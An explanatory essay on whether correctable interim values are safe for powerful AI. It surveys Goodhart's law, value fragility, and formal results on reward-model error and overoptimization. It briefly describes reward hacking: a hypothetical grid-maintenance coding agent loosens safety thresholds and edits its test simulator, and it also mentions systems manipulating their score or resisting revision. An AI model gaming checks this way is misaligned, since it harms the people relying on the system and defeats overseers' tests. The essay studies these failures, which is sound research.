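# How powerful optimization can amplify small errors in values before they are corrected

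## The argument and the proposal it challenges

Anyone who builds an AI system that can act on a large scale has to decide what it should aim at. Human values are hard to specify because people disagree about them, change their minds, and often find out what they want only when they get something else. One approach, computed idealization, is to work out in advance what people would value after ideal reflection and give the system the result. Another is to let the system act on an interim value, which everyone expects to revise, while people go on thinking about what they want. The objection to relying on interim values is that a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong value may do large or lasting damage before anyone revises it.

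### The case for values that people can revise

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) made the best-known proposal for computing an idealized version of human values. According to the discussion forum LessWrong's summary, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict the wishes people would have if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the kind of people they would like to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and use the desires that converge to generate its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The result need not be final. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky allowed that the extrapolated volition might choose to change its own workings, or to write something other than an AI. Even so, people would not have to do the reflecting themselves, because the extrapolation would do it for them.

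The main argument for interim values is that people can find mistakes and undo them. To do this, they only need to recognise eventually that something has gone wrong, which is much easier than knowing the right answer beforehand, and easier still once they have seen how a value works in practice. By contrast, an error in the procedure for computing idealized values would affect everything the system did afterwards, unless the procedure happened to correct itself.

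Current practice leans towards revising AI systems' values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, does not use "good values" to mean a fixed set of correct ones. Anthropic calls the document "no doubt flawed in many ways". It also wants the models to prioritize not undermining human oversight and correction over ethics, on the grounds that current models can make mistakes.

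*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal version of the case. It models a person who cares about many attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. If the objective stays fixed, then under certain conditions the robot eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. If the person changes the objective at regular intervals, each time after checking how the robot has allocated resources, the person gains, even on adversarial assumptions about the robot's behaviour. Two assumptions make this result less reassuring. The person must be able to tell how strongly each attribute affects their own welfare, which is hard to reconcile with having left attributes out of the objective. The set of states the robot can reach also never shrinks, so any loss can be reversed under a new objective.

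A familiar worry about this approach is that the system might resist revision. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define corrigibility as the problem of getting a more intelligent successor to allow modifications, or even help with them, despite its incentive not to. But the argument against relying on interim values applies just as well to a system that accepts every revision as soon as people make it.

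### A department that counts papers

The argument's terms also apply to a case without computers. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that measures research success by publication count and maximizes that count. Research improves at first. But the members have limited time, and the count does not reflect whether a paper is significant or original, so they end up flooding the journals with variations of the same paper.

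Suppose the department's members would agree, after adequate reflection, that they want significant and original work. That is the *true value*, the standard that determines whether any provisional rule is right. For now, the head of department thinks that good researchers are productive ones. This rougher idea, which she expects to refine, is the *interim value*. Promotion committees need something they can apply, so she tells them to count publications. The count is the *proxy*, the objective they actually work to. With an AI, the proxy is whatever objective its designers give it or train it on. The proxy can miss the true value because the interim value does, or because it captures the interim value badly.

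*Optimization pressure* is how hard anyone searches for ways to raise the count. A department applies much more of it by making every hire and promotion depend on publications than by mentioning them at the yearly review. One can measure the pressure in a machine by how many options it searches, or by how far its behaviour moves from the ordinary. The *correction cycle* is the time from one possible revision of the rule to the next. It is longer than the time between committee meetings, because someone has to notice that the papers have become less substantial, the department has to agree on a response, and the new rule has to take hold.

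As an invented example, suppose the department has 6,000 hours of research time a year, and a paper is worth less when fewer hours are spent on it. Nobody can measure that worth directly.

| Hours per paper | Papers a year (proxy) | Worth of each paper | Total worth (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 400 | 15 | 8 | 120 |
| 200 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

Cutting the time per paper from 600 hours to 400 raises both the number of papers and their total worth, perhaps because the members had been polishing too much. With further cuts, the number of papers doubles twice while their total worth drops. This is *overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls.

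Suppose the department reviews its rules every five years. If the members drift slowly, they may have cut their time only to 200 hours a paper by the review, and total worth will have fallen by 10. If they reach 100 hours a paper within months, total worth is 30 instead of 100 for most of the five years. The rule, its error and the review date are the same in both cases. Changing the rule stops the thin papers, but it doesn't bring back the careful colleague who left in the second year. *Lasting damage* is harm like this, which remains after people have corrected the value that caused it.

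### The argument in four premises

1. Any interim value is somewhat wrong.
2. The gap between what the interim value recommends and what the true value recommends widens with optimization pressure.
3. A highly capable system can apply enough pressure to open a wide gap within one correction cycle.
4. Some of the resulting damage survives the correction.

Therefore, being correctable does not by itself make an interim value safe to pursue.

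The conclusion is modest, largely because of the words "by itself". Premise 3 is about what a system *can* do, so the argument is not a forecast. Someone could accept all four premises and still think harm unlikely in a given case, for example because the system is weak or its task is narrow. But they could no longer offer the possibility of revision as their only reason for confidence.

Premise 1 is the least contested. Anthropic concedes it about its own document, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from the assumption that nobody can list everything people care about. According to Neth, a proxy can go wrong by leaving out things that matter, by weighing the right things wrongly, or by following something that merely correlates with what matters. How much harm a small error of any of these kinds would do depends on whether value fragility is true, the claim that strong optimization of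 slightly different values leads to outcomes of very different worth.

### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

Premise 2 is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, as he recalls in *Goodhart's law*, an account reposted in 2018.

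At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention Goodhart's law. Later wordings came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), wrote the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

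Goodhart's law is weaker evidence for premise 2 than its fame suggests. Goodhart himself calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The original wording is also weaker than the premise. When a regularity collapses, the measure stops being informative, but it does not follow that the thing people cared about gets worse, let alone that it keeps getting worse as the pressure rises. Goodhart also explains the collapse by incentives. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set it like to report success. A machine can search through a list of plans without anyone gaming a target.

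In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes how optimization can cause harm without any gaming. He writes that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

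The department example shows why. The count leaves out hours per paper, but those hours come from the same 6,000. Time spent improving one paper can't be spent writing another, so anyone who maximizes the count will cut the time per paper to the least that journals accept, even if they have nothing against quality. An optimizer would have no reason to change a variable that didn't compete with its target for resources.

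Russell qualified his remark with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, grants that the remark is probably true where maximizing drives the variables in the objective to values they would not naturally reach. The remark is less obviously true where those variables only need to take some plausible value. A department that has to publish twelve papers a year, rather than as many as it can, might leave quality mostly unchanged. Premise 2 is therefore safest as a claim about open-ended maximizing over things that compete for resources.

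### Speed and permanence

A gap that widens with optimization pressure may still widen slowly. Neth stresses that the theorems in this area describe only the long run and imply nothing about the rate without further assumptions about the path an optimizer takes. Premise 3 therefore needs separate evidence about what systems can do and how quickly people respond. Neth gives two reasons for thinking AI is a worse case than a university department. The first is that developers already train AI systems under a great deal of optimization pressure and will probably use more as computing power grows. The second is that the same mistake does more harm when a system operates across the whole planet. Only the first reason bears on premise 3, because a system's reach affects how large the damage is but not necessarily how fast the gap opens.

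The other half of premise 3 is the length of the correction cycle, and noticing the error may well be the slow part. A bad proxy's effects on true value can arrive late. Even when people see that things are getting worse, they may not be able to tell whether the optimizer or something unrelated is the cause.

Premise 4 has the least to do with optimization. Whether damage lasts depends on what the system has affected. A department can rewrite a promotion rule in an afternoon, for example, but rebuilding a research group takes much longer.

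### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Not safe" can mean several things, and they do not all need the same premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Large damage: great harm before the next revision, which people may later repair | 1, 2 and 3 | The system acts on enough of the world for a wide gap to matter |
| Lasting damage: some harm, perhaps small, remains after the correction | 1, 2 and 4, with 3 only in a weak form | Moderate pressure is enough to reach something that people cannot restore |
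| Catastrophe: harm that is both enormous and permanent | All four, with 2 and 3 in strong forms | The part that survives correction includes most of what people value, or their ability to correct anything further |

The claim of lasting damage is in one respect the easiest to defend, since it does not require a very fast system. If each cycle causes a little irreversible harm, the harm adds up however diligent the reviews are. The claim of catastrophe requires much more than the other two combined, because the same damage has to be both enormous and permanent. Establishing each property separately is not enough, since a system could do enormous damage that people later repair, and trivial damage that they never can, without coming near a catastrophe.

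### Where the replies bear

One reply to premise 3 is to review and correct the system so often that even a fast one cannot get far between corrections. Neth discusses a version in which people let a system maximize a proxy until they notice things getting worse, then switch it off, build a better proxy and start again. This requires people to be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, and the system to let them switch it off.

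Mild optimization, the pursuit of a goal with deliberately limited optimization pressure, also bears on premise 3, but from the other side. Its defenders can fully accept premise 2. They argue that if the gap grows with pressure, developers should build systems that apply little of it, even if those systems are capable of more. The obvious doubt is whether a system limited in this way would still do enough to be worth having.

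One reply to premise 4 is to give the system a conservative interim goal. The system aims to keep options open and limit side effects rather than achieve as much as possible, so that little of what it does outlasts the value that prompted it. But keeping options open is itself an interim value, and someone has to decide which options count.

The remaining reply concerns premise 1. Its proponents grant that any interim value starts out wrong but deny that the error has to persist. A system whose values are roughly right, and include wanting to make them more right, might look for its own mistakes and fix them. That would also reduce the problem in premise 3, since correction would no longer wait for a human meeting. If self-correction works, it also works for a computed idealization that starts out slightly wrong, so the argument against interim values does not automatically favour computing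 values in advance.

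## What makes an error in values small

Premise 1 is hard to assess because of the word "somewhat". A value can be very close to the true value and still lead to a much worse outcome, or be further off and lead to nearly the same one. The error in the value is therefore different from the loss that people suffer when a system acts on it. The usual measure of that loss is *regret*, the true value of the best available outcome minus the true value of the outcome the system brings about. Premise 1 matters to the argument only if small errors can produce large regret.

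### Four ways to be wrong

An interim value can weigh the right things wrongly or leave something out. It can also have the wrong shape, for example by treating the thousandth unit of a good as worth as much as the first, or it can match the true value in every familiar case but differ from it in new ones.

Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between parks (a) and libraries (b), and the true value of a split is √a + √b. Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the one before, so the best split is even.

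| What the system maximizes | Parks | Libraries | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b (no error) | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | none |
| 1.1√a + √b (wrong weight) | 54.8 | 45.2 | 14.13 | 0.1% |
| a + √b (wrong shape) | 99.75 | 0.25 | 10.49 | 26% |
| √a (libraries missing) | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 29% |

A 10% error in the weight reduces true value very little, because true value is nearly flat around its peak. For small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A weight of 1.2 loses 0.4%, and even a weight of 2 loses only 5%.

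The wrong shape is much worse, even though the system still values both goods. It counts every unit spent on parks as a full point, so it keeps moving money out of libraries until they have a quarter of a unit left.

Errors that show up only in new cases are harder to catch. If √a is replaced with a straight line that has the same slope at 50, the system maximizes 0.0707a + √b. With a budget of 100 it picks the even split, and nobody reviewing its decisions would find a fault. But however large the budget gets, it will give libraries 50 units and the rest to parks. Its objective stays the same as the budget grows, but the town loses 9% of the achievable value at 400 units and 24% at 10,000.

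The harm from leaving something out of a system's values depends on how well people can do without it. A town with no libraries still has its parks, so the loss stops at 29%. Suppose b is clean water instead, and true value is √a + ln b. A system that ignores water drives b towards zero, and ln b falls without limit. Every further tenfold cut in the water supply lowers true value by another 2.3 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive the general conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective causes an arbitrarily large loss.

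The harm from an error also depends on how goods combine. If true value were √(ab), each good would be worthless without the other, so leaving out libraries would reduce true value to zero. Yet raising the exponent on a by 10% would reduce it by only about 0.1%, so a slightly wrong weight can do little harm even where an omission would destroy all the value.

### Value fragility and its critics

Yudkowsky named value fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He illustrates this with cases that include almost all of human value but lack one part.

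A powerful mind whose values were missing boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, might replay a single, highly optimized experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky argues that most maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He sees wanting novelty for its own sake as a quirk of human evolution that other minds need not share. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, and so feel that it was making discoveries or helping friends while doing neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

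All three are missing attributes, and their values combine more like √(ab) than √a + √b. Variety is worth little if no one experiences it, and unvarying experience is worth much less than varied experience. Someone who thinks the parts of a good life mostly add up independently should expect a smaller loss from omitting one. Yudkowsky allows that "not every single blow will shatter all value" and claims only that more than one possible blow would. He also says the full case depends on about three quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay is better read as a statement of the thesis than as a proof.

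One reply is that these cases all involve someone writing a list of human values and forgetting an item, when developers are more likely to have a system learn values from examples. A person describing a face in words could easily forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on photographs will nearly always include them, even if it gets some details slightly wrong. If learned values are wrong in the same mild way, a future built on them might fall short of the best one possible and still be wonderful.

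This is a good reply to the worry about omissions, but a weaker one to the worry about new cases. A model that generates typical faces stays close to its training photographs, whereas an optimizer searches for whichever image scores highest as a face. Image classifiers can give very high scores to patterns that no person would recognise as anything. Learning from examples makes a value accurate for cases like those examples, but strong optimization may lead to different cases.

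Fragility is how much the worth of the outcome changes when someone changes the value a system acts on. It depends on the system and its circumstances as well as on the value itself. A maximizer with unlimited control and a system that picks at random among reasonably good options could hold the same flawed value and produce very different futures. Some of the disagreement about fragility comes from treating it as a property of human values alone. Someone who imagines one system taking over the world may call value fragile, while someone who imagines many systems that people keep adjusting may call it robust, and they may not disagree about human values at all.

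The phrase "slightly different" has a similar problem, because two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way a machine represents the world. Some popular illustrations don't involve slight differences on any measure. The AI that turns the world into paperclips, for example, optimizes for something people barely care about. A fairer test would be an AI trained to be honest and helpful whose concept of honesty is slightly wrong. Nobody knows how much optimization pressure would make that system's behaviour terrible.

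Some values aren't fragile. A system whose goal is to have at least one paperclip can make one and leave everything else alone. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, most mistaken goals do little harm, as long as pursuing them doesn't cause suffering.

Value fragility is also separate from whether people who start with slightly different outlooks would reach the same values after reflection. They might all reach the same values and still find a future strongly optimized for slightly different ones worthless. Or they might reach different values but be happy to live in each other's ideal futures. The argument against relying on interim values depends on values being fragile, while convergence affects whether errors would shrink by themselves.

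### Close on average, or close everywhere

Small errors in values are provably safe if "small" means small for every possible outcome. Suppose the proxy's score is always within ε of the true value. A system that perfectly maximizes the proxy then has a regret of at most 2ε, because the proxy can underrate the best outcome by at most ε and overrate the outcome the system chooses by at most ε. If values run from 0 to 1 and the error never exceeds 0.01, people can lose at most 0.02, however powerful the system is.

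The largest error also matters for more limited optimizers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on this method's regret, and the bound grows with the reward model's largest error. Because this is only an upper bound, a large error somewhere allows high regret but doesn't guarantee it.

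Nobody can check a proxy against every possible outcome, so developers test it on a sample to estimate how often it is wrong, or how wrong it is on average. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how much safety this testing provides. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives true value to the lowest level available, regardless of the starting point or optimization method. They also define a partial version, in which true value ends up at or below some level η, so the regret is at least the gap between η and the best available value.

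The simplest case is a world with finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy disagrees with the true value on at most a certain fraction of states. If no state has a true value of exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee as soon as it allows a single wrong state. Such a proxy matches the true value everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores as 1. A strong optimizer then chooses the worst state because it has the highest score.

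Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where a system controls two switches. A true value is given for each of the four settings, and the proxy gets three of them right:

| Setting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With two switches, someone could check every setting. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so twenty switches have more than a million. Ruling out a catastrophic proxy would then require an error rate below one in a million.

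People who regard more states as perfect are safer, because a catastrophic proxy must underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one (provided people's values take at least three different levels). If 1,000 states in a million are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 1,001. Cross and colleagues find no such protection in a continuous world, where values vary smoothly and run the full range from 0 to 1. There, some catastrophic proxy passes the test no matter how small the tolerated error is or how rarely the proxy may exceed it. Its score spikes over the worst state, in a region so small that random sampling almost always misses it.

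These theorems show only what is possible. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural" and that they have shown nothing about how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training favours. One obvious assumption is that training favours simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the choice of programming language, and in theory that choice can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low. So the theorems refute the claim that a low error rate guarantees safety, but they don't show that a proxy with a low error rate is dangerous.

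Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute people care about, a case Neth had criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for omitting. Such a proxy's score rises whenever any of these attributes rises, but the proxy may trade them off at the wrong rates. Strong optimization then leads to the frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Optimizing some proxy of this kind will push true value down to η or below exactly when the frontier contains an outcome worth η or less.

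In the town example, the frontier consists of all the ways to spend the whole budget, and its worst points put everything into one good. A system that maximizes 2a + b counts both parks and libraries, yet it spends all 100 units on parks and loses 29%, as much as a system that ignores libraries. It can't lose more than that, because it always spends the whole budget. Naming every attribute therefore offers some protection where every point on the frontier is tolerable. But the theorem allows the rates to be wrong by any amount, so it doesn't show that small errors in them cause large losses.

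Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models by the language models they produce after training. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test set for reward models, predicted which reward model would do better much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set did, and its correlation with the result was even negative. Which examples a reward model judges correctly seems to matter, as well as how often it is correct.

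*Fidelity Regret* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. Language models proposed designs guided by a proxy score, and the experimenters measured regret against two reference standards. Against the first, for which enumeration put the proxy score's regret at 0.771, more optimization raised the regret of the chosen designs from 0.558 to 0.674. Against the second, for which the enumerated regret was zero, more optimization lowered regret from 0.313 to 0.199. The selection process was the same in both comparisons, but they differed in whether the proxy score was wrong about the designs that optimization favored.

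### How much a safe objective must specify

If the error has to be small in every situation a capable system might reach, specifying a safe objective could take a great deal of information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to put a lower bound on how much, for objectives that score only outcomes and not how the system reached them.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator so the code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once it had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

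In the formal model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome and gives the system a proxy reward. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The *mutual information* between the two rewards measures, in bits, how much information the proxy gives about the true reward. If the designer conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long.

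Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any performance below a safety threshold T, which lies somewhere between two values. The first, the *contemporary value*, is the best expected result of uninformed behaviour, and they think of it as the designer's situation before anyone deploys an AI. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the *primordial value*, is the best expected result of pursuing an uninformed goal. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the whole world to suit a meaningless score. They expect the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

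Their theorem is that, under conditions discussed below, a proxy that keeps expected true reward at or above T must satisfy

**I ≥ (1/p) × D(T‖q)**

Here I is the mutual information, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that comes from pursuing an uninformed goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. In this case it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one with probability q:

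D(T‖q) = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome from the bad ones. When T is 0.5, D is about 4 bits if q is one in a thousand and about 9 bits if q is one in a million.

The other factor, 1/p, depends on what the system can bring about. For each outcome, there is a highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could achieve it. Averaging this probability over the environments that might be real gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers. If p is small, the designer can't rely on naming one safe outcome, because that outcome will probably be impossible.

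A toy case shows why the factors multiply. Suppose each outcome is independently either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer must specify the objective before learning which one. The proxy therefore has to favour safe outcomes across the groups, and knowing about one group doesn't help with another. Each group requires D bits on average, so the total is at least D/p.

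The bound may or may not be prohibitive. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easy to store. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for their coding agent. A single outcome there is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

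But D depends on how hard it is to find *some* safe outcome, which can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. Finding one would take a terabyte only if a random outcome had about one chance in 2 to the power of 8 trillion of being safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare, since random text is almost never a working program and the odds get exponentially worse as the text gets longer, but this is an assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

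### Do values generalize?

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A system that learned a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group.

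Grouping should help a lot, because it is easier to reach some outcome in a large group than one particular outcome. "The lights stay on" covers a vast number of histories, and a competent grid operator can achieve one of them in almost any environment. If p for that group is close to 1, the multiplier almost disappears. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization probably won't solve the designer's problem, but they consider environments without chance and assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption removes the main advantage of grouping, because it makes a large group no easier to reach than a single outcome.

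It is also doubtful that the groups are independent. Blackouts, floods and famines are different outcomes, but people object to them for overlapping reasons. In the town example, two square roots determine the value of every possible split. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar structure, in which reward is a weighted sum of features of behaviour. Feedback on one comparison then provides information about weights that apply everywhere, and under further conditions the total regret of a repeatedly repaired proxy stays within a known bound. But if the list of features leaves out something people care about, more feedback about the weights won't add it.

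The theorem supports a strong conclusion about values that don't generalize, but a much weaker one about human values, which generalize at least partly. The conclusion about human values depends mainly on how well they generalize to situations nobody has faced, which the theorem assumes instead of proving.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective once, before the system learns about its environment. An interim value is fixed only until the next revision. 1/p was so large because the designer had to plan for every possibility, but people revising an interim value can use what they have since learned about which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to make it less important to get the objective right at the start, but they leave open when it would avert a catastrophe. They prove that modest information can be enough if the designer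 limits the system's capabilities.

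## Why stronger optimization widens the gap

Limiting a system's capabilities makes a wrong value safer only if wrong values do more harm in more capable systems. Premise 2, that the gap widens with optimization pressure, implies that they do. Demski and Garrabrant make the same claim, writing that optimization "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want. The claim holds for some kinds of proxy error and fails for others.

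### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional Goodhart* affects every inexact proxy. A score is partly true value and partly error, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for large errors. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone will get players who are worse than it expected from their height. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores in advance.

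In *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy tracks the true value in ordinary cases, but optimization leads to extreme cases where it may not. Near the ground, for example, height can serve as a proxy for wind speed, but the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so climbing higher may no longer lead to stronger wind. A proxy can also fail when the underlying relationship stays the same but people have learned a simplified version of it. The town that used a straight line to estimate the value of parks went wrong this way once its budget grew.

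*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. A language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. With AI, the other agent could be the system itself, if it is capable enough to manipulate its own score. The models in the *Scaling Laws* experiments were too weak to do this, so the patterns they showed may not hold for stronger models.

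Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. This is weaker than premise 2, as is Goodhart's original remark. Extremal Goodhart fits the premise best. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system gets stronger.

### A case where more optimization helps

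Suppose a system scores n options and takes the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. True value and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an option picked at random has an expected true value of 0. Because true value and error vary equally, an option's expected true value is half its score.

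| Options searched | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The pick falls short of the best option by 0.45, then 0.95, then 1.42. The gap widens, as premise 2 requires, but nobody is harmed. Searching more options always improves the expected result, and it can keep improving without limit. People following Bayes' rule would halve every score, which would spare them disappointment but wouldn't change the pick, because the halved scores have the same order.

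The argument against relying on interim values therefore depends on cases where true value falls as optimization pressure increases, not just on a widening gap. It is strongest where true value falls below its starting point.

### When large errors are not rare enough

An option can score highly because of true value, error or both. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why a mixture is most likely when both are normally distributed. Each additional point of either is harder to find than the last, so a high total is most likely to come from a moderate amount of each. For example, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 points of each as from 6 points of error and no true value.

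This changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning very large ones are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One option in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. True value still follows the normal distribution, so it almost never exceeds 5. The highest scores therefore come almost entirely from error. The pick from 1,000 options has an expected true value of about 0.4, and the pick from a million has about 0.04. When the errors were normal, these values were 2.3 and 3.4.

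The heavy-tailed errors have the smaller standard deviation, 0.87 compared with 1, so anyone who compared the two proxies on a sample of ordinary options would probably prefer the proxy with heavy-tailed errors, which is the one that fails.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical sequel to the post, proves the general result for independent errors. If the error's tail is heavier than exponential and true value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, strong enough selection brings expected true value back to that of an option picked at random. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no ceiling, expected true value rises without limit as selection strengthens.

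The word "catastrophic" may be too strong for a return to the starting point. One commenter on the first post pointed out that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that its worst case was harmless. Someone replying in the same discussion compared the term to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another, and added that a random action by a superintelligent system might put the world into a random state that nobody could undo.

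But if the errors are independent of true value, selection can't make the expected result worse than a random pick. An option with higher true value needs less error in its favor to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as an option with lower true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a reward model that has learned from people's judgments. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before this training, even with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is evidence against this failure in current systems, but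 they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in many real-world settings.

### Useless or harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. In the paper's simplest examples, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy's error is independent of the true value.

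In the weak case, where the error follows an exponential distribution, expected true value rises at first and then stays level as optimization gets stronger. When the errors are small, it levels off at roughly one average error below the maximum.

If the error follows a power law, as in the 1/x³ example, expected true value rises and then falls back to its average of 0.5. This is the strong case, in which further optimization eventually erases the earlier gains. Among the options that pass a high threshold, those with lower true value needed larger errors to pass. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it. The highest scores therefore tend to go to options with lower true value, so proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the options that pass.

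El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 moves that limit to the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

These numbers depend on true value having a ceiling. If true value also follows a power law, the decline can start much later. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it started only at about the top one in four million. If true value has the heavier tail, there is no decline and the gap doesn't widen. The correlation among the top options approaches 1, because exceptional options stand out by more than any error is likely to add.

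### Errors that depend on true value

The assumption of independence is convenient but often implausible. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* discussed the post's example of an expert who reads proposals for making AI safe. The expert's mistakes about ordinary proposals might be close to random noise. But if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert may badly misjudge it precisely because it is bad.

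El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of dependence can have a much worse result than a return to the average. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so checking those two statistics would reveal nothing unusual. But worse options have errors with heavier tails. A strong enough optimizer therefore selects the worst options, because they are the most likely to have enormous errors, and expected true value falls without limit.

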